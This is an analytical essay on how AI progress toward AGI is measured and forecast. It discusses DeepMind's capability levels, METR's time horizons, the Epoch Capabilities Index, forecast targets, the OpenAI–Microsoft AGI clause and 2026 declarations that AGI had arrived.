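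The evidence for a strong first factor is much better than the evidence for its decline. The fall from 92% to 77% is between two groups of seven models, and the 64% figure comes from only four models. Krakauer compared his results with randomly shuffled data and confirmed the first factor in every group large enough to test, but he never confirmed a second. Some of the decline may also come from benchmarks becoming too easy. Once most models score close to the maximum, chance accounts for more of the remaining difference between them.

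Krakauer also reports that when he removed the general factor, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated. He interprets this as a trade-off between skills, which would support Gopnik's view that abilities conflict. But the method itself produces negative correlations. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general factor, the remainders must roughly cancel out, which forces their average correlation to about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though the pattern among the pairs may still be informative, since advanced mathematics and science stayed positively correlated.

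A general factor, however strong, wouldn't show that AI systems have even profiles. Suppose three models score 20, 30 and 40 on memory and 70, 80 and 90 on mathematics. One factor explains all the differences between them, because the two scores rise together, yet every model scores 50 points lower on memory than on mathematics. The five benchmarks also don't test long-term memory, vision or hearing, which were among GPT-5's weaker areas. Krakauer's results therefore support using one number to rank models on this kind of work, but they don't show that a model with a high number can do everything a person with similar mathematical ability can.

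### People are uneven too

Defenders of a single grade can point out that nobody is good at everything, yet we describe people as generally intelligent and schools give them overall marks. The comparison with people also shows a problem with rules that penalize every weakness. A deaf person who got full marks on the other nine abilities in the AGI Score and zero for auditory processing would average 90%, but would score under 40% on Fourati's measure. It would be absurd to conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. Deaf people can read, write and use sign language, and if we accept those alternatives, it is hard to justify ignoring every workaround an AI system uses.

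The 100% mark on the AGI Score is also demanding. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered all the areas tested, which is a higher standard than a college degree. Many well-educated adults would fall short, so a system that scored 95% wouldn't necessarily be less capable than they are.

This reply is a good reason not to demand an even profile, but it doesn't show that a single grade is as informative about machines as about people. An employer who learns that an applicant has a mathematics degree can assume that she will remember tomorrow what she learns today. The same inference fails for GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. We know from long experience which human abilities go together, so we can infer a good deal from a person's overall mark about abilities the test didn't measure. We have much less experience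 with AI systems, and each new model can change the pattern.

A profile is therefore better for anyone choosing a system for a particular job. A company that wants to transcribe recorded meetings needs good speech recognition and writing, and may not care whether the system remembers last week's meeting. A school that wants a tutor to follow a pupil for a year would care a great deal about memory. One overall score can't show both of them which system suits their needs. In April 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-5.5 at the top of its overall index by three points, but found that it trailed the leading models on hallucination. For a law firm that needs accurate citations, that weakness could easily matter more than the lead.

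A single grade is more useful for comparing many systems or following progress over several years, when ten separate results would be hard to take in. It is also safer when the ranking doesn't depend on the rule for combining scores, which anyone who publishes a grade could check by calculating both the average and the geometric mean. If both put the systems in the same order, the choice of rule probably doesn't explain the ranking. Readers need the separate scores to find out why the two orders differ, as they do for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

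## Whether a level shows how close the next one is

Someone who hears that AI has reached "level 2 of 5" may conclude that level 3 is near. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The levels come in order, so AI will reach level 3 before levels 4 and 5.
2. We know how far level 3 is from level 2.
3. We know how fast AI is improving, and that speed will hold.
4. The methods developers now use can take AI to level 3, and won't stall on something it requires.

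The first premise holds for DeepMind's levels 2 to 4 by definition, because a system that beats 90% of skilled adults at a task also beats 50% of them. It is doubtful for OpenAI's stages because they name different activities. The other three premises need evidence that neither scheme contains. Morris and colleagues don't claim to provide it. They warn that progress may be nonlinear and suggest that a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level especially fast.

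### The gaps between percentiles

With one assumption, we can turn DeepMind's percentiles into distances. Suppose that skilled adults' ability at a task follows a bell curve. Each threshold then lies a certain number of standard deviations above the median skilled adult:

| Level | Threshold | Standard deviations above the median | Step from the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50th percentile | 0 | |
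| Expert | 90th percentile | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| Superhuman | expected best of 1,000 people | 3.24 | 0.91 |
| Superhuman | expected best of 1 million people | 4.86 | 2.53 |

Moving from Expert to Exceptional takes almost as large a gain in skill as moving from Competent to Expert, even though it takes a system past only 9% of skilled adults instead of 40%. The percentages differ so much because people are spread more thinly towards the top of the skill curve.

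Superhuman, which means "better than everyone", has no fixed place on the curve, because the more people practise a skill, the better the best of them is likely to be. The final step could therefore be the shortest in the table or about twice as long as any other. Far more people write English than predict protein structures, so reaching Superhuman may take a much larger improvement in writing than in protein structure prediction.

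The step into level 2 could be long too. In the earlier example of a writing test, a system that wrote like the average adult would score 2.5 of the skilled group's standard deviations below Competent, which is more than the distance from Competent to Exceptional.

These distances all depend on the bell curve, and we can't tell from percentiles whether the curve is right. Suppose we measure programmers by how much working code they produce, and a few produce a great deal. If the natural logarithm of output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a programmer at the 90th percentile produces 3.6 times as much as the median programmer, and one at the 99th produces 10.2 times as much. The step from Competent to Expert is then 2.6 times the median programmer's output, and the step from Expert to Exceptional is 6.6 times.

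The choice of unit changes the forecast. An AI system that gained half a standard deviation a year would need about 2.6 years for the first step and 2.1 years for the second. If it added one median programmer's output each year, it would need 2.6 years for the first step and 6.6 for the second. Both calculations use the same ranking of programmers and the same percentiles. Percentiles therefore give an ordinal scale, and anyone who wants an interval scale has to justify a unit separately.

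A general system's level also depends on how many tasks it can do. A system that needs to pass 90 tasks and has passed 89 may still be far from the next level, because the tasks that remain are probably the ones its developers found hardest. The last one it needs might take longer than the previous twenty.

### Progress inside a level

Levels can also hide progress. A system that improves from the 50th to the 89th percentile on every task gains 1.23 standard deviations but stays at the Competent level. Another 0.05 standard deviations makes it Expert. Someone who watched only the level would see no change for nearly all of that improvement, then a sudden jump.

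A low level that hasn't changed for three years is therefore weak evidence that the next one is far away, and a recent rise is weak evidence that another will follow soon. A forecaster needs a finer scale to estimate how close the next level is, and the two best-known candidates are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### METR's time horizon

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it arrives at the number:

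1. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed.
2. It gives an AI agent the same tasks, with six independent runs at each.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

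One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter. If b is 1, for example, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR tested GPT-5, which it gave a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results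 on the rest.

The time horizon picks up progress that DeepMind's levels miss. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is a 180-fold increase. Yet Todd didn't think Opus 4.6 and its contemporaries had reached Competent AGI.

#### The measurement ceiling

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. To make an estimate, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. The estimate was twice the one for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee couldn't tell whether this apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

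Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because people have to do them to measure how long they take. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

Much of METR's later testing has looked different. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested how well Opus 5.5 judges conceptual arguments. Five tasks are too few to fit a reliable curve across many task lengths, though they can reveal a good deal about what a model can do.

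On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement. The longer tasks should help with the ceiling, although their human completion times are also estimates.

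#### What the errors mean in months

Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. If that rate holds, we can convert errors in the horizon into errors in a forecast:

error in months = 4 × log₂(size of the error)

The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. The starting point for forecasting when AI will reach a particular horizon is therefore uncertain by about 15 months.

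The human times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without treating those times as exact. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is nearly five months of progress if horizons double every four months.

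The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are too high by the same factor, correcting them lowers the trend line without changing its slope. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the slope too.

Even a correct slope doesn't show that each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

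#### From test tasks to real work

METR says that an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks come from a few technical fields, have clear instructions, and can be scored automatically. Its figures for how long the tasks take humans are also closer to the time a new employee would need than to the time needed by someone who already knew the project.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are too artificial and the people METR timed were too small and biased a sample. He is right that nobody should use it to predict a replacement date. But "almost nothing" goes too far, since a model that can do 12-hour programming tasks half the time is clearly more useful to a programmer than one limited to 4-minute tasks.

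The gap between performance on METR's tasks and performance in real work can be large, according to data from inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Estimates of current METR horizons, extrapolated from the Epoch index, are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google.

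These figures need careful reading because Naam had already raised OpenAI's result to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and by his account METR's times could be as much as ten times an expert's. The choice of success rate also affects how capable the agents seem. The 46% that OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks sounds much more impressive than 80% of 16-minute tasks, though both describe the same company's agents in the same autumn.

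A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. A forecaster could add 20 months only if real work followed the same trend after a fixed delay. Naam finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, so the delay is increasing. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to establish the long-run rate, but they are a good reason not to assume that a trend on test tasks applies to work in general.

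### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of test by combining many benchmarks. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time because, as Epoch AI explains, bad and terrible models both score 0% on it, while good and superb models both score 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how to solve this by linking benchmarks through models that have been tested on several of them.

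The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. It then predicts the model's score as

score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−a(C − D))]

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the published scores together. If two models both fail a hard test, their results on an easier one can still show which is better and by how much.

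Suppose that on one benchmark, each 10 index points triple the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model that starts at 50% rises to 75% after 10 points, 90% after 20, and 96% after 30. The percentage gains shrink, but each step on the index is the same size. If the formula describes AI systems correctly, the index is therefore an interval scale, which, like Celsius, has no true zero.

Epoch puts the pace of the best models at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that 5 index points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months at Epoch's pace and every 3.7 months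 at OpenAI's, both close to METR's four months.

The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule of thumb comes from models METR had already tested. Developers have also worked hard on coding, which affects both measures.

The bigger problem in forecasting AGI levels is that nobody knows where they lie on the index. Starting from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 points and gaining 14 points a year, AI would reach Competent AGI in 15 months if that level were at 180 points, and in 32 months if it were at 200. The choice of threshold changes the forecast far more than the choice between Epoch's pace and OpenAI's, and there is no evidence for either threshold.

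### Will the pace hold?

The pace of AI progress may already have changed. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI) that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only abilities that are easy to measure.

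Suppose a gap between levels would have taken three years to close at the old rate. At twice that rate it would take 18 months, and across METR's range it would take 12 to 28 months. If AI keeps making research faster, the gap could close in less than 12 months.

METR's best guess is that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning behind that estimate, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This disagreement matters for forecasts because spending can't keep growing faster forever, whereas a feedback loop between AI and research might strengthen.

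The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that bottlenecks or errors in the estimates could delay it. He notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. If people who study AI progress professionally can misjudge its current rate, a numbered level is unlikely to give a newspaper reader a better idea of it.

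The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, and computers can check the answers, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

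### Does the present path lead there?

DeepMind's next level requires competence at most cognitive tasks, and many of those tasks have no answer key. METR has begun to test some of them. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results don't show that AI has stopped improving. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

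Suppose the next level requires AI to do 90 tasks out of 100, and developers know how to improve it on 80 of them. Even if progress on those 80 is fast and easy to measure, the date of reaching the level will depend on when AI can do at least 10 of the other 20. That might happen next year because of a new training method, or it might take decades.

A precise measure can miss progress that comes from a change of method. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a common standard for comparing companies' models. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the improvement in that period came from further training after the model had learned to predict text,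 so anyone forecasting AI's abilities from perplexity alone would have expected very little improvement.

The measure has improved again since GPT-5.3, but it still doesn't show which abilities a given improvement will bring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

### Forecasts and their targets

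Researchers who give dates for AGI don't derive them from levels. Shane Legg, for example, estimates a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. In a 2011 blog post, he had already given 2028 as the mean of his forecast for human-level AGI. He wrote that post twelve years before he helped write the DeepMind paper, so he can't have based the forecast on its levels.

Shah and colleagues chose a higher target, Exceptional AGI. They are very uncertain about timing but consider it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030. They also expect no large jumps in ability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They base the 2030 date on separate judgements about AI development, not on the level.

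Some other forecasts use targets that don't match any DeepMind level. Metaculus, a site where the public makes forecasts, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about the first "general" AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 with its own AGI question. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a "superhuman coder" is an important milestone.

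| Forecast | What has to happen | Physical task required? |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | one system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an Atari game | no |
| Metaculus, "general" | one system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well at exam questions and programming problems | yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | the philosopher Nick Bostrom believes that AGI exists | left to his judgement |
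| AI Futures Project | AI does the coding of an AI company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply | no |
| Legg's "minimal AGI" | AI does the cognitive tasks people typically can, and testers can't find a failure after months of trying | no |

A system could be Exceptional on DeepMind's grid and fail the second Metaculus question because it couldn't control a robot well enough to build the car. Another could pass the first question without being Competent, since nothing on that list requires it to manage a project for a week or remember what it learned the day before. A superhuman coder might be bad at most other jobs. Bostrom could also change his mind even if the technology stayed the same.

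These differences explain part of the spread in dates. Metaculus forecasters expect the "general" system later than the "weakly general" one, and since both questions are on the same site, the obvious reason is the harder criteria. Similarly, a forecaster can consistently expect superhuman coding soon and full AGI much later.

But different targets can't explain every disagreement. According to Naam, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario predicted that by late 2026, AI would be able to do software tasks that take people months. He cites Todd's more recent estimate of 30 to 40 hours, and argues from company data that success on real work is far more limited. Some of that gap comes from using different kinds of task. The rest is a dispute about how fast AI is improving and whether test results carry over to real work, which agreeing on a definition of AGI wouldn't resolve.

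### How readers interpret numbered stages

Goldman complains that OpenAI's stages give a false impression of systematic progress. This is partly a claim about how the stages affect readers, which an experiment could test. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AGI levels, so the idea that they create false confidence is plausible but untested.

METR's chart has no levels, but there is anecdotal evidence that people have used it to judge how close AGI is. Second Thoughts complained in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) that many people had taken the original study as confirmation that AGI was less than five years away, when it had little bearing on AGI and was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. If readers can infer a date for AGI from a chart of programming tasks, they can presumably infer one from "level 2 of 5". But the example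 also suggests that removing the numbers from AGI levels wouldn't stop people from inferring dates.

A closer comparison is a 2006 marketing study in which Joseph Nunes and Xavier Drèze gave loyalty cards to 300 customers of a car wash. Half received a card that needed eight stamps for a free wash, and the others received one that needed ten, with two already stamped. Both groups had to buy eight more washes, but 34% of the customers whose cards already showed some progress completed them, compared with 19% of the rest.

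The study measured how hard people would work for a reward, so it is only suggestive about when they would expect a technology to arrive. A direct test would give three groups the same description of an AI system and ask when they expected AGI. One group would also read that the system was at "level 2 of 5", another that it was at "level 2 of 10", and the third that it was a "reasoner", with no number. If the first group gave earlier dates than the second, the total number of levels would be influencing their forecasts, even though it contains no information about how fast AI is improving.

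## Shared vocabulary, jargon and the power to declare AGI

Levels could help people discuss existing AI even if they don't help predict when the next level will be reached. Defenders say that people who mean different things by "AGI" can use levels to find out where they disagree. Critics reply that levels hide the same disagreement behind more jargon.

### What levels offer people who disagree

In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes three people discussing AGI. One means o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with access to tools. Another means AI that could run civilization without humans. The third means AI that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. Because they all say "AGI", they may think they are talking about the same thing.

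Toner criticizes the word AGI and doesn't discuss levels, but her example is a good test of them. On DeepMind's grid, the first speaker would have to say how well o3 does on most cognitive tasks, which probably puts it at Emerging. The second is describing something close to Superhuman, with the highest level of autonomy. The two might then find that they agree about what o3 can do and disagree only about what to call it. The third speaker's idea doesn't fit on the grid, because Morris and colleagues grade what a system can do, not how it works. Knowing this is also useful, since no test score could settle an argument about consciousness.

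Levels give people a shared vocabulary only if everyone uses the same scheme. "Level 2" and "Competent" mean different things on different scales, so people who adopt levels because "AGI" is ambiguous can end up with several ambiguous terms.

One way to tell useful shorthand from jargon is to replace the level with its definition. "This system is Competent at writing English" becomes "this system writes English at least as well as half of skilled adults", and a listener knows what evidence to ask for. "This system is a Competent AGI" becomes "it does most cognitive tasks at least as well as half of skilled adults", and the listener has to ask which tasks, and how many. If the speaker can't answer, the level made the claim sound more definite than it was. DeepMind's vocabulary therefore works better for single tasks than for whole systems, although arguments about AGI are about whole systems.

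### The illusion of consensus

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. The first is the illusion of consensus, in which people use a shared term in a way that suggests they share a goal when they disagree about it. Journalists, researchers and marketing departments repeat "AGI" so often that it sounds like a settled idea, and the argument about what AI research should aim for never takes place.

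They object to contested concepts only when the disagreement is hidden. People also disagree about what privacy means, and some scholars think this helps the concept adapt to new technology.

This argument applies mainly to the term "AGI" used without a definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues even cite the DeepMind paper as an example of work that avoids this problem, because in it Morris and colleagues set out how accounts of AGI differ in their goals, predictions and risks. If the problem is hidden disagreement, publishing levels with their definitions helps to address it, but a headline that gives the level without the definition brings it back.

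Two of the other traps are more of a problem for levels. One is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions that someone will eventually have to make. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things researchers have meant by generality, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of goals it can pursue, and its ability to handle unfamiliar data. DeepMind's scheme does choose among these by grading the range of tasks, but it leaves the list of tasks to a future benchmark, which is a fairly clear case of generality debt.

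The other trap is to present a choice as purely technical when it depends on values. Suppose a benchmark has forty programming tasks and two that involve comforting a distressed person. A system's level will mostly reflect how well it programs, and no measurement can show that forty to two is the right proportion. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues allow that society-wide levels could make such choices visible if the definition of each level included the specific risks it was meant to address.

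They also consider the reply that better definitions would solve these problems, and reject it on three grounds:

- A single unifying goal conflicts with having many specific ones.
- The words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype however carefully researchers define them.
- If the field does need one overall goal, it should be to benefit people.

The first and third concern goals, and a scale doesn't have to be a goal. Geologists grade minerals by hardness without wanting minerals to be harder. But in AI, scales and goals are hard to separate because companies trying to build AGI wrote the best-known scales.

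The second ground is a claim about how people react, and it applies to levels as much as to the word "AGI". The headline that called ChatGPT "an emerging AGI" is a little evidence for this claim, because it dropped the original caveat. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a version of the AGI goal that avoids the traps.

### Toner's more specific terms

Toner thinks AGI used to be a good term. When researchers coined it in the early 2000s, AI systems each did one thing, such as filtering spam or reading postal codes. Every definition of AGI was so far off that people could use the term loosely and still be understood. She compares the concept to a cloud, which looks like a single point from a distance. Current systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'.

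She argues that because AI's abilities are uneven, it could meet some definitions of AGI long before others. If AI had improved smoothly from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

Toner therefore asks what people want to say when they use the word. Some want to say that the world will change once AI passes a certain point. She advises them to name the point and explain why it matters, and offers several candidates:

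| Milestone | Why it would matter |
|---|---|
| AI research and development is fully automated | AI could start improving itself very fast |
| AI is as adaptable as people | many people could lose their jobs for good |
| AI no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else | it could do without us |
| AI is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | we would have to treat it very differently |

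Others only want to say that AI still has a long way to go. They can say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or "superintelligence", which she thinks is still far enough away for a vague word to be useful.

Levels already address Toner's main complaint, that one word covers many thresholds, but uneven abilities make each level ambiguous too. A system that matches skilled adults on 70% of tasks is "Competent" under some readings of "most" but not others. Toner also cites AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's remark that phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over and mean very different things to different people, and DeepMind defines its general levels with very similar phrases.

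Toner's milestones are useful partly because each comes with a consequence, so an employment ministry can follow adaptability and ignore consciousness. They also don't have to happen in any particular order. But none has happened yet, so they don't help someone compare two models on sale today.

Specific terms can stretch as well, as OpenAI's "research intern" may have done, so Toner's "fully automated" research would also need a pass mark.

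### A contract that depended on AGI

This problem had larger commercial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, because their partnership gave the word AGI legal force. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Goldman reported in 2024 that OpenAI's own board would decide when the company had achieved AGI.

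Willison points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition than the charter's "most economically valuable work". The companies apparently agreed. In December 2024, The Information reported that they had set a financial test in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

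The profit test would be easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it has little to do with general intelligence. A very profitable advertising system might meet it, while a system that cured diseases and gave the cures away would have trouble doing so. The public would also have misunderstood any announcement based on the test, because OpenAI's published definition was still the one in the charter.

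#### The unpublished levels paper

WIRED reported in June 2025 that the clause had affected a debate inside OpenAI about an unpublished paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". Unnamed sources told the magazine that the paper's specific statements about future AI could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later, and that the Microsoft partnership was one reason for holding the paper back. OpenAI replied that the five levels were an early attempt to classify stages and terminology, and that the document was not a scientific research paper.

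Outsiders can't tell how much the contract mattered, and a company can have ordinary reasons for not publishing a draft. But if the sources are right, the episode supports the defenders of levels on one point. While the term is vague, a company is free to choose when to declare AGI, but a published scale lets others object that it hasn't yet met its own definitions.

#### How the clause ended

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) said that the revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

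An outside panel was a sensible choice, since OpenAI would gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. But a panel also needs a test, and the public wording that Willison collected doesn't show what this one would have looked for. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

Two months later, the companies changed the terms again. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that its licence would run until 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. Microsoft doesn't say so outright in the announcement, and the companies haven't explained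 why they made the change.

Whatever their reasons, they replaced a disputed concept with two dates and a cap on payments, none of which requires a panel of experts. If they had written "Competent AGI" into the contract instead, the panel would still have had to settle everything that DeepMind's definition leaves open.

### The "AGI era"

By September 2026, apparently much less money depended on the word "AGI" when OpenAI's executives used it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said that "in some ways" we were "into the AGI era now". He added that the model that crossed most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra, or the next one.

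That is much weaker than saying that Astra is AGI, because it allows that AGI may not exist yet. The AGI Society attributes a firmer statement to the same interview: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Stratechery's lightly edited transcript doesn't contain it. Brockman may have said it somewhere else.

Brockman called AGI a "blurry" concept and said OpenAI had once expected it to arrive at a moment everyone would recognize. For him, the main question is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and he doesn't mind if it does so by writing notes to itself instead of changing its weights. A model that took excellent notes could therefore satisfy him and still get zero for memory storage on the AGI Score, which treats such notes as a workaround.

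Jensen Huang was less cautious, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more GPUs, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He also wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

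It was his second such declaration that year. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to $1 billion in value within five to 20 years. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) noted that few AI researchers accept this definition, which is narrower than most.

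Still, the March claim had a definition that someone could test. The September claim had none, and if AGI had already arrived in March, it is hard to see what had changed by September except the example. TechSpot (2026) wrote that Huang sounded both times as if he were trying to sell more chips. Nvidia benefits when customers believe that its hardware produces AGI. That doesn't make him wrong, but it does mean readers need evidence they can check, and in September he gave no standard to check it against.

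The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made much the same objection within hours, complaining that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". A level would have helped here, because if Huang had written that Astra matched the median skilled adult on at least 90% of a published list of tasks, Marcus could have disputed the list or asked for the results.

### Comparing Astra with published tests

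On 10 September the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The comparison starts from the premise that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. The proposals include Turing's imitation game, a coffee-making test, a test in which a robot becomes a student, and DeepMind's levels.

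It also gathers Astra's results on current benchmarks, many of them reported by OpenAI:

| Benchmark | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

These results show strength in several fields, but they don't establish an AGI level. On DeepMind's grid, 72.6% on OSWorld could be Emerging or Expert, depending on how well skilled adults do on the same tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 scores include a human comparison, but ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

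The AGI Society carefully distinguishes what each system did. OpenAI announced its proposed Navier–Stokes solution within days of Huang's post, but credited it to a stronger internal model and used Astra to formalize and check the proof. A company that combines the best results of several systems can make it look as if one system has all their abilities. Parts of the comparison need the same caution, because the AGI Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test of whether a machine can originate something its designers can't account for. Astra may well do at least as well, but that is an inference from the earlier models' results.

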